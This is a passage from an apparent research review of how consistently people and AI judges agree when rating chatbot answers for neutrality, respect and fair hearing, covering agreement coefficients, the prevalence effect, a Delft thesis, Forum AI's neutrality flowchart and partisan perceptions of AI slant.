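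If the cases were AI answers and a minus meant "unfair", the two raters would have flagged seven answers between them but none in common. A developer who wanted to remove the unfair answers would not know which rater to believe, so the alpha of −0.03 would be more informative for that purpose than the agreement rate of 0.94.

AC1 can be high even when one rater doesn't read the answers. If one rater says yes to everything and the other says no to 5% of the answers, AC1 is 0.95. The formula assumes that nearly unanimous raters are certain, but they may just be bored. It also assumes that an even split between yes and no means the raters are guessing, although half the answers in the first set may simply be unfair. When one label dominates, AC1 is so close to raw agreement that it adds little information.

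The two camps have argued for years. *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng, 2013) set out 13 paradoxes in the standard coefficients, and Krippendorff replied with a "dissenting view" of these "so-called paradoxes". He returned to the subject in *Misunderstanding Reliability* (2016). According to Feng and Zhao, he denied that AC1 is generally a chance-corrected coefficient and stressed that the data must vary enough to estimate reliability. Feng and Zhao reply that the paradox persists even in data that pass his test for adequate information. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that complaints about kappa and alpha have multiplied since 2013, but that both coefficients still dominate.

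Krippendorff's position seems stronger for fairness ratings, which are usually collected to find the rare failures. But it supports only the conclusion that we don't yet know whether the raters in the second set are reliable, not that they are unreliable.

### The Delft study of parliamentary speech

*Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows how much measured agreement can depend on the choice of coefficient. Liu and a trained collaborator independently scored 200 short passages from UK House of Commons debates on public safety. They scored each passage on three items from the Discourse Quality Index, a widely used instrument for rating political debate. On respect for groups, a passage scores 0 if the speaker disparages a social group, 1 if the reference is neutral, and 2 if the speaker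 explicitly affirms the group. On counterarguments, which resembles fair hearing, a passage scores 0 if the speaker doesn't engage with opposing positions, 1 if the speaker names one without a substantive reply, and 2 if the speaker engages with its reasons.

| Item | Liu's scores, lowest to highest | Collaborator's scores | AC1 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for groups (0–2) | 6, 178, 16 | 0, 188, 12 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
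| Counterarguments (0–2) | 101, 4, 95 | 186, 12, 2 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Level of justification (0–3) | 3, 37, 141, 19 | 21, 67, 111, 1 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Liu's preregistered plan named weighted kappa as the main statistic. Liu switched to AC1 when the labels turned out to be heavily skewed, and disclosed the change. Under the original plan, Liu would have reported poor agreement on all three items.

On respect, much of the gap between 0.94 and 0.25 comes from the prevalence effect. The coders gave the same score to 88% of the passages, and that score was nearly always a 1. But Liu found six passages disparaging and the collaborator found none, so they never agreed that a passage failed. The 0.94 is therefore no evidence that two people could identify disrespectful speech with this rubric.

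The kappa of 0.05 on counterarguments is a different matter. Liu gave the top score to about 48% of the passages and the collaborator to 1%. On 85 of the 200, Liu gave a 2 where the collaborator gave a 0, the largest gap the scale allows. Even the AC1 of 0.48 is probably too generous. Gwet's formula for ordered scores, applied to the label counts in the table, gives about 0.29. (The reported figures fit a chance term only a third as large as his. The correction hardly affects respect, which falls to 0.93.)

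Liu blames the anchor for the top score, which requires the speaker to engage "substantively with the opposing position's reasons". Liu gave credit for any substantive engagement, even when the speaker only reframed the issue. The collaborator gave the score only for explicit rebuttals that named the opposing position. Both readings are defensible.

The thesis also had four language models score each passage five times, and combined the scores by taking medians. The models' explanations support the diagnosis. On one passage, Haiku gave a 2, Sonnet a 1 and Qwen a 0, and their explanations differed on whether answering an objection that nobody had raised counts as engagement. On another, Sonnet gave a 1 on one attempt and a 0 on the next, with nearly the same reasoning each time.

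However, the combined AI scores matched the collaborator's on 67% of passages and Liu's on only 45%. Liu wrote the rubric and may have applied an understanding of it that was not written down. The models were also prompted to choose the lower score when in doubt, which would bring their scores closer to the stricter coder's. The thesis includes no test of a revised anchor, so the diagnosis is plausible but unproven.

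Liu tested whether the AI ensemble could stand in for a human coder. The ensemble passed if its AC1 with Liu was within 0.10 of the collaborator's, allowing for sampling error. It passed on all three items, with AC1s of 0.74 for justification, 0.89 for respect and 0.48 for counterarguments. It could pass on counterarguments with a low AC1 because the collaborator's agreement with Liu was also low, so Liu advises against using the ensemble alone on that item.

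These results all come from one pair of coders, one of whom wrote the rubric, scoring politicians' speeches. AI answers may have a different spread of scores, and raters may disagree about different things.

### When failures are rare

The most direct remedy is oversampling, in which a developer adds answers that are likely to fail, such as the output of a weaker model, answers that users complained about, or good answers with one side's reasons deleted. If we add four such answers to the second set and both raters say no to all four, alpha rises from −0.06 to 0.70.

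The raters still disagree about the same two answers, though, so the higher alpha gives no new information about those. Developers could reach almost any alpha by adding obviously insulting answers. They should therefore include borderline failures among the added answers, and report agreement on the added answers separately from agreement on a random sample of ordinary ones. They also can't estimate the chatbot's failure rate from the enlarged set, because they chose how many failures to add.

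Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that alpha varied less between AI judges when the labels were more balanced. They tested whether each judge gave consistent verdicts on refusal when a response to a regulated-advice or automated-decision request was translated or paraphrased. Across translations, the labels were so uniform that alpha ranged from 0.00 to 0.86 for five judges and was undefined for the sixth, which gave the same label every time. Paraphrases produced more balanced labels, and alpha was between 0.63 and 0.82 for all six.

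They recommend reporting raw agreement together with a chance-corrected coefficient. The label counts belong there too. An alpha of −0.06 is alarming by itself, but a reader who also sees 80% raw agreement and 18 yeses out of 20 ratings can tell that the raters had almost no failures to detect. In the Delft study, the counts let a reader distinguish the shortage of disrespectful passages from the disagreement over what qualifies as a counterargument.

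Calculating agreement separately for each category is clearer still. Agreement on "no" is twice the number of answers that both raters rejected, divided by the total number of noes from both raters. In the first set, this is 8/10, or 80%, the same as agreement on "yes". In the second, agreement is 16/18, or 89%, on "yes" and zero on "no". In Gwet's 125 cases, it is 97% on plus and zero on minus. In the Delft study, agreement on disparaging speech is zero, and agreement on the top counterargument score can't exceed 4%, because the collaborator used it only twice.

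A report of these percentages should also give the counts. The zero for "no" in the second set is based on two ratings, and it would have been 100% if the raters had rejected the same answer. Before retraining or replacing the raters, the developer should have them rate more answers that deserve a "no".

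## How closely do raters agree on respect, neutrality and fair hearing?

The best direct evidence is on neutrality, where two experts using detailed rules to judge AI answers on news and politics reached an alpha of 0.72. There is almost no useful evidence on respect, because chatbots are so rarely rude, and agreement figures for fair hearing in AI answers are scarce. Studies of human-written text provide some of the missing evidence.

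### Forum AI's neutrality ratings

Forum AI is an organisation that builds evaluations of AI systems with panels of experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisation turned its experts' reasoning into a rating procedure. Forum AI showed senior practitioners the same AI outputs and asked them to explain their judgements in detail. For news and politics, the experts came from fields such as journalism, intelligence analysis, foreign policy and law. They differed in emphasis but tended to follow similar steps, first deciding what kind of response the prompt called for and then looking at how the answer handled the prompt's premises.

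Forum AI's neutrality procedure is a flowchart that follows the same order. The rater sorts the prompt by type before judging the answer, because a reply that is neutral for one type of prompt may not be neutral for another. The table applies four of the published principles to invented prompts about the voting age.

| Prompt type | Invented prompt | What a neutral answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "Write a speech in favour of votes at 16." | Makes the case. Refusing is a failure of neutrality. |
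| Loaded | "Why do politicians want clueless teenagers to vote?" | Corrects the premise without overcorrecting |
| Normative | "Should the voting age fall to 16?" | Presents the positions in a balanced way, without steering |
| Open-ended | "What should I make of the voting-age debate?" | Calls the issue nuanced only if it explains real complexities |

Each named rule comes with examples of answers that pass and fail. The flowchart ends in a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer is approximately neutral. A companion paper, *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), reports that the full flowcharts are proprietary, so other researchers can't try them with new raters.

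Two experts independently judged about 160 answers that Forum AI had kept out of its calibration work, and their alpha was 0.72 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.83). For answers that failed, the experts also judged whether the political lean was left, right or unclear, with an alpha of 0.65 (interval 0.51 to 0.78).

Forum AI's minimum is 0.67, and both intervals extend below it. Judging by the width of the neutrality interval, about one in five bootstrap samples gave an alpha under 0.67. For political lean, the main estimate is also below the minimum. By Krippendorff's convention, the alpha of 0.72 for neutrality supports only tentative conclusions, though Goldfarb and colleagues describe the result as "strong consensus".

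Agreement on ordinary answers might be lower still. Forum AI deliberately includes extra examples of rare categories. The experts had about 100 of the 160 answers to classify by lean, so around 60% seem to have failed. At that failure rate, an alpha of 0.72 means that the experts agreed on about 87% of the 160 and disagreed on about 21 answers. Wilde and colleagues ran an AI grader on ordinary answers from four leading models, and it failed between 17% and 30% of them. If the two experts disagreed at the same rate on ordinary answers, the prevalence effect would lower alpha to about 0.61.

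The flowchart also settles some questions on which people could reasonably differ. Without it, raters might disagree about whether a one-sided speech can be neutral if the user asked for one. The rule for directed prompts removes that disagreement. The 0.72 therefore measures how consistently two experts applied Forum AI's definition of neutrality, and they might have agreed less if each had used their own. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that other definitions are defensible.

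Two raters are also too few to represent experts in general. Forum AI uses calibration exercises to check how carefully candidates reason before they join a panel, which may favour people who approach the task in similar ways. Neither paper reports the two experts' politics. Agreement of 0.72 would be more impressive between a conservative and a progressive than between two people who vote the same way. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might produce different labels.

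Forum AI also has a stake in these results, because its benchmark can be extended with tasks for particular customers. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own products, and the same reasoning applies to an evaluator that reports on the reliability of its own method.

A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody rated the same answers without the flowchart, so we can't tell how much of the agreement is due to it. Untrained people might have reached 0.4 on neutrality, or 0.7. Goldfarb and colleagues compare expert-guided judges with "uncalibrated" ones, but those judges are AI agents rating the credibility of sources.

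### Other ratings of AI answers

Respect is hard to study in AI answers because so few are disrespectful. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), two people labelled the utterances in five interviews with a chatbot, checking for antisocial or impolite responses among other things. Neither found any, so their raw agreement was 100% and alpha was undefined. This does not show that they would have recognised a condescending reply.

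*DyMT-ESB* (2026) studies social bias in AI responses, a related problem. Three people gave each response a yes-or-no label under written guidelines, and the researchers reported Gwet's AC1 because one label was much more common than the other. They describe the agreement as moderate, which is a rather weak result because AC1 tends to be high when labels are this uneven.

Some checks on neutrality ratings are too small to be informative. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) had two people classify 15 AI outputs from each dataset by the technique each output used to approximate neutrality. On harmful questions, the raters differed on three of the 15 outputs, but their kappa was low. Fisher and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. A small sample makes kappa unstable but doesn't systematically lower it, so uneven labels may be part of the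 explanation. Agreement on 12 of 15 outputs is also compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

The largest set of human fairness ratings comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 contested issues, such as abortion and gun control. Each person stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each. They used a five-point scale to mark how much they agreed with statements such as "This AI response is fair", "This AI response includes my view" and "I approve of this AI response".

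Stray and colleagues compare average approval ratings from people on the conservative and liberal sides of an issue. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, approval of answers that gave each side a paragraph averaged 0.68 on the conservative side and 0.69 on the liberal side. Approval of answers written from the conservative side's perspective averaged 0.74 on the conservative side and 0.48 on the liberal side.

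The data suggest widespread mild approval of the balanced answers, not a split between strong approval and strong disapproval. Two equal averages alone wouldn't show that individuals agree. Averaged over the survey's seven statements, 42% of ratings of balanced answers were 0.75 or higher and 4% were 0.25 or lower. For one-sided answers, 14% were 0.25 or lower. The dataset is public and has about 19 raters for each answer, so other researchers could calculate alpha for every statement.

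Alpha would be easier to interpret for "This AI response is fair" than for "This AI response includes my view", because the answer to the second depends on the rater's own view. The representativeness scores in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), the DeliberationBank paper, have the same problem. They reflect how well an AI-written summary of public opinion covers one person's opinion, so a low alpha is to be expected. For every model tested, the average score was lower for people who said they held a minority opinion.

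### Ratings of human-written text

Researchers have rated human-written political text for much longer, and their results give some idea of how much agreement to expect on AI answers. The comparison is imperfect because online comments contain far more insults than AI answers do, and few commenters try to present both sides.

News reports are probably the closest match, since readers expect them to be balanced. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), three researchers sorted news texts about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict into seven categories, such as "biased against Israel" and "unbiased". An unbiased text had to represent all sides fairly and avoid loaded language, so the label combined neutrality with fair hearing. Cohen's kappa was between 0.65 and 0.68, close to Forum AI's result. The researchers labelled the texts independently but met weekly to resolve disagreements,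 so their later labels may have been more alike than those of three strangers with the same guidelines.

*Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality* covers 3,862 YouTube and Twitter comments on American television news. Agreement differed sharply between items. Alpha was 0.67 for incivility, which is roughly the opposite of respect. It was 0.69 for whether a comment expressed a liberal view and 0.76 for whether it expressed a conservative one, but only 0.23 for rationality, which covered reasoning and background information.

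The prevalence effect doesn't explain the poor result on rationality, because the coders disagreed more often about what counts as reasoning. About 21% of the comments counted as rational and about 15% as conservative, so both labels were uncommon, but the coders gave the same label to 94% of comments on the conservative item and to only 70% on rationality.

German researchers have found better agreement on narrower items. *AQuA* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) used two collections of online comments that trained coders had scored on a four-point scale, from "clearly not present" to "clearly present". Most items concern things a coder can point to, such as insults, sarcasm, vulgar language or a reference to another user's argument. On a test set of 130 comments from one collection, every item had an alpha above 0.67, and the average was 0.83. On 159 comments from the other, 20 of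 21 items had an alpha above 0.67, and the average was 0.74.

The German respect item is narrow because it covers only whether a comment contains "expressions of respect or thankfulness". An AI answer that treated both sides of the voting age debate with complete respect but never thanked anyone would get the lowest score.

Long training can produce even higher agreement. In *Measuring Deliberation's Content*, Stromer-Galley (2007) developed a scheme for coding Pittsburgh residents' online discussions of school closures. She and another coder spent nearly two months developing the scheme and training with it, then did nine more rounds of practice. Cohen's kappa on the final codes was between 0.75 and 1.0. Kappa was 0.86 for elaboration, which means any reason, example or explanation a speaker gave for an opinion. Stromer-Galley chose not to count a speaker's reasons, which she thought extremely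 difficult in open conversation, or to rate their quality.

Rating fair hearing requires some judgement of quality, because an answer can mention an opposing reason without taking it seriously. Raters can disagree widely on that judgement, as in the Delft thesis, where the two coders barely agreed on engagement with counterarguments.

### The results side by side

The table collects the main figures. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

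| Item | Material | Raters | Training | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (yes/no) | AI answers on news and politics (Goldfarb and colleagues) | 2 experts | Flowchart and calibration exercises | Alpha | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) |
| Political lean (left, right, unclear) | AI answers that failed on neutrality (same study) | 2 experts | As above | Alpha | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) |
| Factual claim supported (yes/no) | Claims from AI answers (Wilde and colleagues) | Experts with fact-checking experience | Written standard | Alpha | 0.39 (0.26–0.51) |
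| Impolite response (yes/no) | Health chatbot interviews (*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*) | 2 people | Not stated | Raw agreement; alpha | 100%; undefined |
| Political bias (7 categories) | Human-written news (*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*) | 3 researchers | Guidelines and weekly meetings | Cohen's kappa | 0.65–0.68 across raters |
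| Incivility (yes/no) | Human-written comments, US (*Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*) | Coders | Codebook | Alpha; raw agreement | 0.67; 84% |
| Liberal view present (yes/no) | Same comments | Coders | Codebook | Alpha; raw agreement | 0.69; 89% |
| Conservative view present (yes/no) | Same comments | Coders | Codebook | Alpha; raw agreement | 0.76; 94% |
| Rationality (yes/no) | Same comments | Coders | Codebook | Alpha; raw agreement | 0.23; 70% |
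| Over 20 narrow items (4-point) | Human-written comments, Germany (Behrendt and colleagues) | Trained coders | Coding scheme | Average alpha | 0.83 and 0.74 in two collections |
| Elaboration of an opinion (yes/no) | Human discussion of school closures (Stromer-Galley) | 2 coders | Nearly two months, then nine practice rounds | Cohen's kappa | 0.86 |

### Which figures can be compared?

Different statistics can give very different values for the same ratings. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which is not about fairness, annotators graded on a scale from 0 to 4. Alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, whereas the reliability of the panel's average was 0.802. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts almost exactly that increase for a panel of three. On a yes-or-no item about completeness, where only 11.8% of the answers were yes, kappa was 0.411 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.846. Both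 correspond to raw agreement of about 88%.

The safest comparisons in the table are therefore between items with the same statistic and scale and a similar balance of labels. The four items from the American comments come closest to meeting these conditions, and they also share the same texts. Forum AI's neutrality item uses the same statistic and a yes-or-no scale, so we can reasonably say that its experts agreed about as well as coders do on incivility. Cohen's kappa is usually close to alpha when there are many texts and the raters use each category about equally often, so we can loosely compare the news figure with these.

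The German averages are harder to interpret. They come from a four-point scale, so they depend on the choice of distance function. They also cover more than 20 items, so they don't show how well the coders agreed on respect alone.

Because of the prevalence effect, raw percentages cannot be compared with alphas unless the balance of labels is known. Anthropic reported 85% agreement between human raters in its even-handedness work. On a yes-or-no item, that would mean an alpha of 0.70 if the labels were evenly split, but only 0.17 if nine in ten were the same. Political text coding often has this problem. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes four studies in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. In all four, raw agreement was above 85% and alpha was below 0.45.

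Alpha depends partly on how evenly the labels are split, so comparing two alphas can mislead even when both come from the same research team. Forum AI's experts had an alpha of 0.72 on neutrality but only 0.39 on whether factual claims were supported. Only 20% of the test claims were unsupported. If the experts labelled about that share as false, their raw agreement was about 80%, compared with about 87% for neutrality. The same rate of disagreement on factual claims would give an alpha of about 0.59 if the labels were split 60/40, like those in the neutrality set. The balance of labels may therefore explain more than half of the gap.

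### Do concrete items beat holistic ones?

Many rubric designers expect raters to agree more on concrete items than on holistic ones. Concrete items cover things the rater can point to in the text, such as an insult or a named source, while holistic items require an overall verdict, such as whether the answer is fair. Much of the evidence fits this expectation. The narrow German items and Stromer-Galley's codes have the highest values in the table.

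In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a person and an AI model rated the same political conversations with chatbots. Weighted kappa was 0.94 for calls to action and 0.90 for named sources and numbers, but only 0.58 for appeals to morals and values. Agreement was also low on whether the chatbot framed the conversation as collaborative. The AI model marked the chatbot down for moralising, while the person usually did so only if the chatbot was openly hostile. Two human raters might show a different pattern of agreement.

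The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the coders who used concrete items were often the ones with the most training. None of these studies ran a fair test, in which the same raters would score the same AI answers on both kinds of item, with the same amount of training for each.

Two results also go against the pattern. Raters judged rationality in the American comments by whether reasoning and background information were present, which sounds concrete, yet alpha was 0.23. For Forum AI's factual item, experts had only to judge whether a claim was supported, but their agreement was poor. Wilde and colleagues also recorded the experts' reasoning and found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, experts could agree on the evidence for the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, but differ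 over whether it was enough for "most".

Agreement may depend more on whether an item leaves the rater to decide how much is enough. Raters always have to decide this when asked "Does the answer engage substantively with the other side?" but rarely when asked "Does the comment contain an insult?" This would explain why raters can agree less on a yes-or-no question about facts than on a verdict on neutrality, if the flowchart has already settled many of the borderline cases. Rubric designers could easily test this hypothesis by replacing "engages substantively" with "gives at least one reason that opponents themselves offer" and measuring agreement again.

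Raters can agree on concrete items that have little to do with what readers value. Behrendt and colleagues compared the trained coders' scores with crowd workers' judgements of whether each comment enriched the discussion. Those judgements had a correlation of 0.40 with proposals for solutions, 0.29 with justified statements, 0.01 with expressions of respect and −0.06 with insults. The crowd was not asked about respect, and rare items can't correlate strongly with anything. Still, a developer who counted thank-yous and insults would learn very little about which comments these readers valued.

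Holistic items have their own validity problem, because people may judge an answer that leaves out their opponents to be about as fair as a balanced one. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, people's average agreement that an answer was "fair" was at most 2% lower for answers that gave both sides equal space than for answers that argued only for their own side. A one-sided answer should fail an item that asks whether it gives one of the opponents' reasons, whichever side the rater is on.

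## Why do raters disagree about whether an answer is fair?

In the voting-age example, the supporter gave the reply a 4 for fair hearing and the opponent gave it a 1. At least five things could produce a difference like this: a rating mistake, an ambiguous anchor on the scale, a gap in one rater's knowledge, different standards of fairness, or different stakes in the question. Several can contribute at once, and you can't tell from the scores alone which ones did.

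### Five causes of disagreement

Slips are the simplest cause. A rater on their fortieth reply might skim the voting-age answer, miss the sentence about opponents' concerns over maturity, and score the answer as though it left them out. Another might forget that 5 is the best score. Each would probably give a different score after a rest.

Raters who are paying full attention can still disagree when an anchor is ambiguous. One example is the anchor "2: the answer names the opposing position but does not develop any reason for it". The reply says that opponents feel teenagers are not mature enough. One rater thinks this is an undeveloped reason and gives a 2. Another thinks that a short reason is still a reason and gives a 3. Although they agree about the reply, they interpret the anchor differently, much as the two coders in the Delft study of parliamentary speech disagreed about what counts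 as substantive engagement.

The response options can also cause disagreement. In *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) asked people to label YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ news by their attitude towards the LGBTQ+ community. In pilot surveys with only two options, "positive" and "not positive", raters agreed less than they did with four (positive, negative, neutral and irrelevant). Yet when the researchers merged the final four-option labels into two, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose slightly, from 0.431 to 0.485. Raters in the pilot probably disagreed more because they had no separate option for neutral or irrelevant comments, though the pilot may have differed from the main study in other ways.

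Raters also can't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. The voting-age reply leaves out the argument that parents and teachers could sway a 16-year-old's vote. Someone who has followed the debate will notice the omission, while a newcomer may assume that immaturity is the main objection. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on slanted news, notes that partisans tend to choose media that match their views. Supporters and opponents therefore probably know different arguments, which can split raters along political lines even when they are all trying to be impartial.

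Two raters who know the same facts and read the form the same way may still have different standards of fairness. Some people think a fair answer gives each side equal space, and others think the space should be in proportion to the evidence. The reply gives three reasons for letting 16-year-olds vote and one against, that they are too immature. A rater who wants equal space will mark the reply down, while one who wants proportion will first consider the evidence for the immaturity claim and may find a single sentence enough if that evidence seems weak.

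Broadcasters faced the same problem decades ago. Political economist Andrew Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*, published by Free Systems, recounts how the Fairness Doctrine of 1949 required American stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics complained that networks avoided such issues for fear of having to give airtime to every side, and the regulator repealed the rule in 1987. Hall's AI example is from February 2024, when Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting had done society more harm. Few people would defend equal treatment in that case. The voting age is a harder case because it depends partly on evidence, such as how 16-year-olds vote where they are allowed to, and partly on values that no study can settle.

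Even the reply's last sentence, which leaves the matter to each country, can seem unfair to some raters. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, points out that a neutral stance may reinforce the status quo. Where the voting age is 18, someone who wants to change it could object that declining to take a side helps keep it there.

Finally, the subject may affect one rater more than another. A 17-year-old who reads that teenagers are not mature enough is reading about themselves, and may give the reply a lower score for respect than a 40-year-old who sees an ordinary report of an opinion. Neither has misread the reply. The difference between them is what the developer asked about on a first-person item, but on a third-person item it is less clear whether the 17-year-old's reaction belongs in the score.

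### How Republicans and Democrats rate the same AI answers

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, have studied how party affects people's ratings of AI answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that in their study, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each, of answers from 24 language models from eight companies. The answers covered 30 political topics, including the death penalty, school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. Participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, and judged which way the answers leaned.

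Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on the direction of the slant, but Republicans thought it was stronger. Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people in both parties thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

Hall found a similar pattern in a later run covering major models released by late summer 2025. Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats did in every model, but Democrats also saw some in three of the five.

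In one answer from the first study, a model made by Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Supporters of abolition could notice such omissions as easily as opponents, which may be why so many Democrats saw a slant towards their own side.

The gap between the parties is harder to explain. Republicans may have been more familiar with the missing arguments, had a stricter standard of neutrality, or felt more strongly about answers that went against their views. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show how much individuals differed, and two Republicans could easily be further apart on a particular answer than the average Republican and the average Democrat.

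The researchers also told the models to be neutral. This reduced the left slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans, and people were more satisfied with the answers. Harrison describes a neutral answer from a Google model that acknowledged uncertainty about the death penalty and gave strong arguments on both sides. But the neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", so some of the improvement may have come from the tone. The voting-age reply already assures readers that both sides raise important points, but it still leaves out opponents' arguments.

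According to Free Systems, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers rated as unslanted. This seems to conflict with the survey by Stray and colleagues, in which people thought answers that argued only for their own side were about as fair as balanced ones. Both results could be right if people often see no slant in answers they agree with, since the people a one-sided answer favours could then rate it as unslanted. This explanation depends on whether the researchers grouped answers by each person's own judgement of slant or by the average judgement, which Hall's essay doesn't specify.

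### The hostile media effect

In 1985 the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment on television coverage of the 1982 massacre in Beirut's refugee camps. They showed the same news reports to Stanford students with pro-Israeli and pro-Arab views. Both groups thought the reports were biased against their own side. This is the hostile media effect that Stray points to.

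Vallone, Ross and Lepper considered two explanations. Partisans may notice and remember different parts of the same report. Or they may agree about what it contained but compare it with what they believe to be true, so a report that treats both sides alike will seem slanted to anyone convinced that one side is right. The second explanation resembles the dispute over equal space. An opponent of votes at 16 who considers the case for them weak may think that a balanced reply makes that case look stronger than it is.

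*The Media Bias Taxonomy* reports that the hostile media effect is stronger in people with more extreme party affiliations, and classes it as a cognitive bias rather than a feature of the media. A partisan's complaint about a particular text may still be valid. An opponent who calls the voting-age reply unfair may be showing the effect, but the reply does leave out two of the opponents' arguments.

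No published study seems to have repeated the 1985 experiment with a chatbot's answers. A proper test would show committed partisans on both sides the same balanced answer and ask which side it favours. The perceived-slant study instead used whatever answers the models produced, many of which may really have leaned left. Its results also don't fit the original effect well. If that effect had dominated, Democrats would have seen a slant towards Republicans, but they mostly saw one towards their own side.

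The results fit the relative hostile media effect better. In this weaker version, both sides may agree on which way a text leans, but the side it goes against sees more bias. The survey by Stray and colleagues also shows little of the original effect, since people on the conservative and liberal sides approved of the balanced answers almost equally. But those averages cover all participants, and the most committed partisans could still have thought the answers hostile.

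Some experiments have tested whether people see news credited to AI as biased against their side, a tendency called the hostile media effect. In *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, 511 people read machine-generated headlines that were for, against or neutral on an issue and were credited to a human, an algorithm or an algorithm with human help. The study found the relative hostile media effect, in which people on opposing sides see different bias in the same news. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* reports two experiments in which 1,197 Americans read an article on gun regulation. People saw less hostility in it when the researchers named an AI system as the author. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* found that readers trusted human journalists more but thought AI journalists were less biased.

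A belief that machines are impartial could therefore make raters more lenient towards AI answers, but a chatbot's political reputation could make them less lenient. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) asked Americans which way ChatGPT leans politically. Among people who were not warned about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Warnings that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party made people in both parties more likely to think so, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant.

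The question was about ChatGPT as a whole, so we don't know whether the warnings would have changed ratings of a single answer. Still, developers can easily keep a chatbot's reputation from affecting the scores by hiding its name, as the perceived-slant study did.

### How much do rater demographics explain?

Studies of human-written text suggest that identity doesn't cause most disagreement, because facts about people don't predict their ratings well. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hu and Collier (2024) found that personas, which are descriptions of someone's demographics, beliefs and similar characteristics, account for less than 10% of the variance in annotations.

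Two camps' average ratings can differ substantially even if a rater's camp explains only 10% of the variance in ratings. Suppose two equally large camps rate AI answers from 1 to 5, and the standard deviation of all the ratings is 1.2 points. If camp explains 10% of the variance, the camps' averages differ by 2 × √0.1 × 1.2, or about 0.76 points. The other 90% would come from differences between answers and between people in the same camp.

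Brown and colleagues also ran their own study comparing people's labels with those of AI models. They used four datasets of online comments and emails that people had rated for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. Three language models labelled the same texts, with three different prompts each, and the researchers looked at what predicted whether a model's label would match a particular person's. The best predictor by far was how much the human raters disagreed about the text, while the raters' gender, race and education mattered little.

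Across these demographic groups, the estimated probability of agreement with a model ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55. The direction of the differences also varied by dataset. White raters agreed with the models more than non-white raters did on offensiveness and politeness, but less in the one toxicity dataset that recorded race.

Brown and colleagues measured human disagreement using label entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives a text the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly split. If ten people split nine to one on a yes-or-no item, entropy is 0.47 and a model can match nine of them. If they split five to five, entropy is 1 and the model can match only five, whichever label it gives. Part of the finding therefore follows from arithmetic, as the researchers acknowledge.

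The finding also does not rule out identity as a cause of the disagreement. Suppose equal numbers of supporters and opponents of a voting age of 16 judge two replies, one slanted towards each side, and everyone calls only the reply that favours their own side fair. An AI model that calls both replies fair will agree with each camp exactly half the time. A rater's camp then does not predict how often they agree with the model, and label entropy is at its maximum for both replies, even though the camps account for all the disagreement. Comparing the camps' average ratings would also miss this, because each camp calls one of the two replies fair.

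With real AI answers, too, how much a rater's position matters depends on the answer. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, the two sides rated one-sided answers very differently but balanced ones almost the same. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, reaches a similar conclusion about political images, using about 82,000 ratings by 5,575 American adults. Different images divided raters along different group lines.

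Brown and colleagues didn't test political party, which may matter more than gender, race or education when the subject is political. Pofcher and colleagues had a Republican, a Democrat and an independent label each of 3,750 YouTube comments, and found a strong association between the raters' politics and their labels. All three labels differed on 11.3% of the comments. But the raters were judging the attitudes in the comments, many of which were openly hostile, so the association could be weaker for polite AI answers.

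For a fairness study, the most useful thing to ask raters is probably where they stand on the issue itself. Gender and education poorly predict whether a rater would lower the voting age, and party predicts it only somewhat better.

### Which causes can better design remove?

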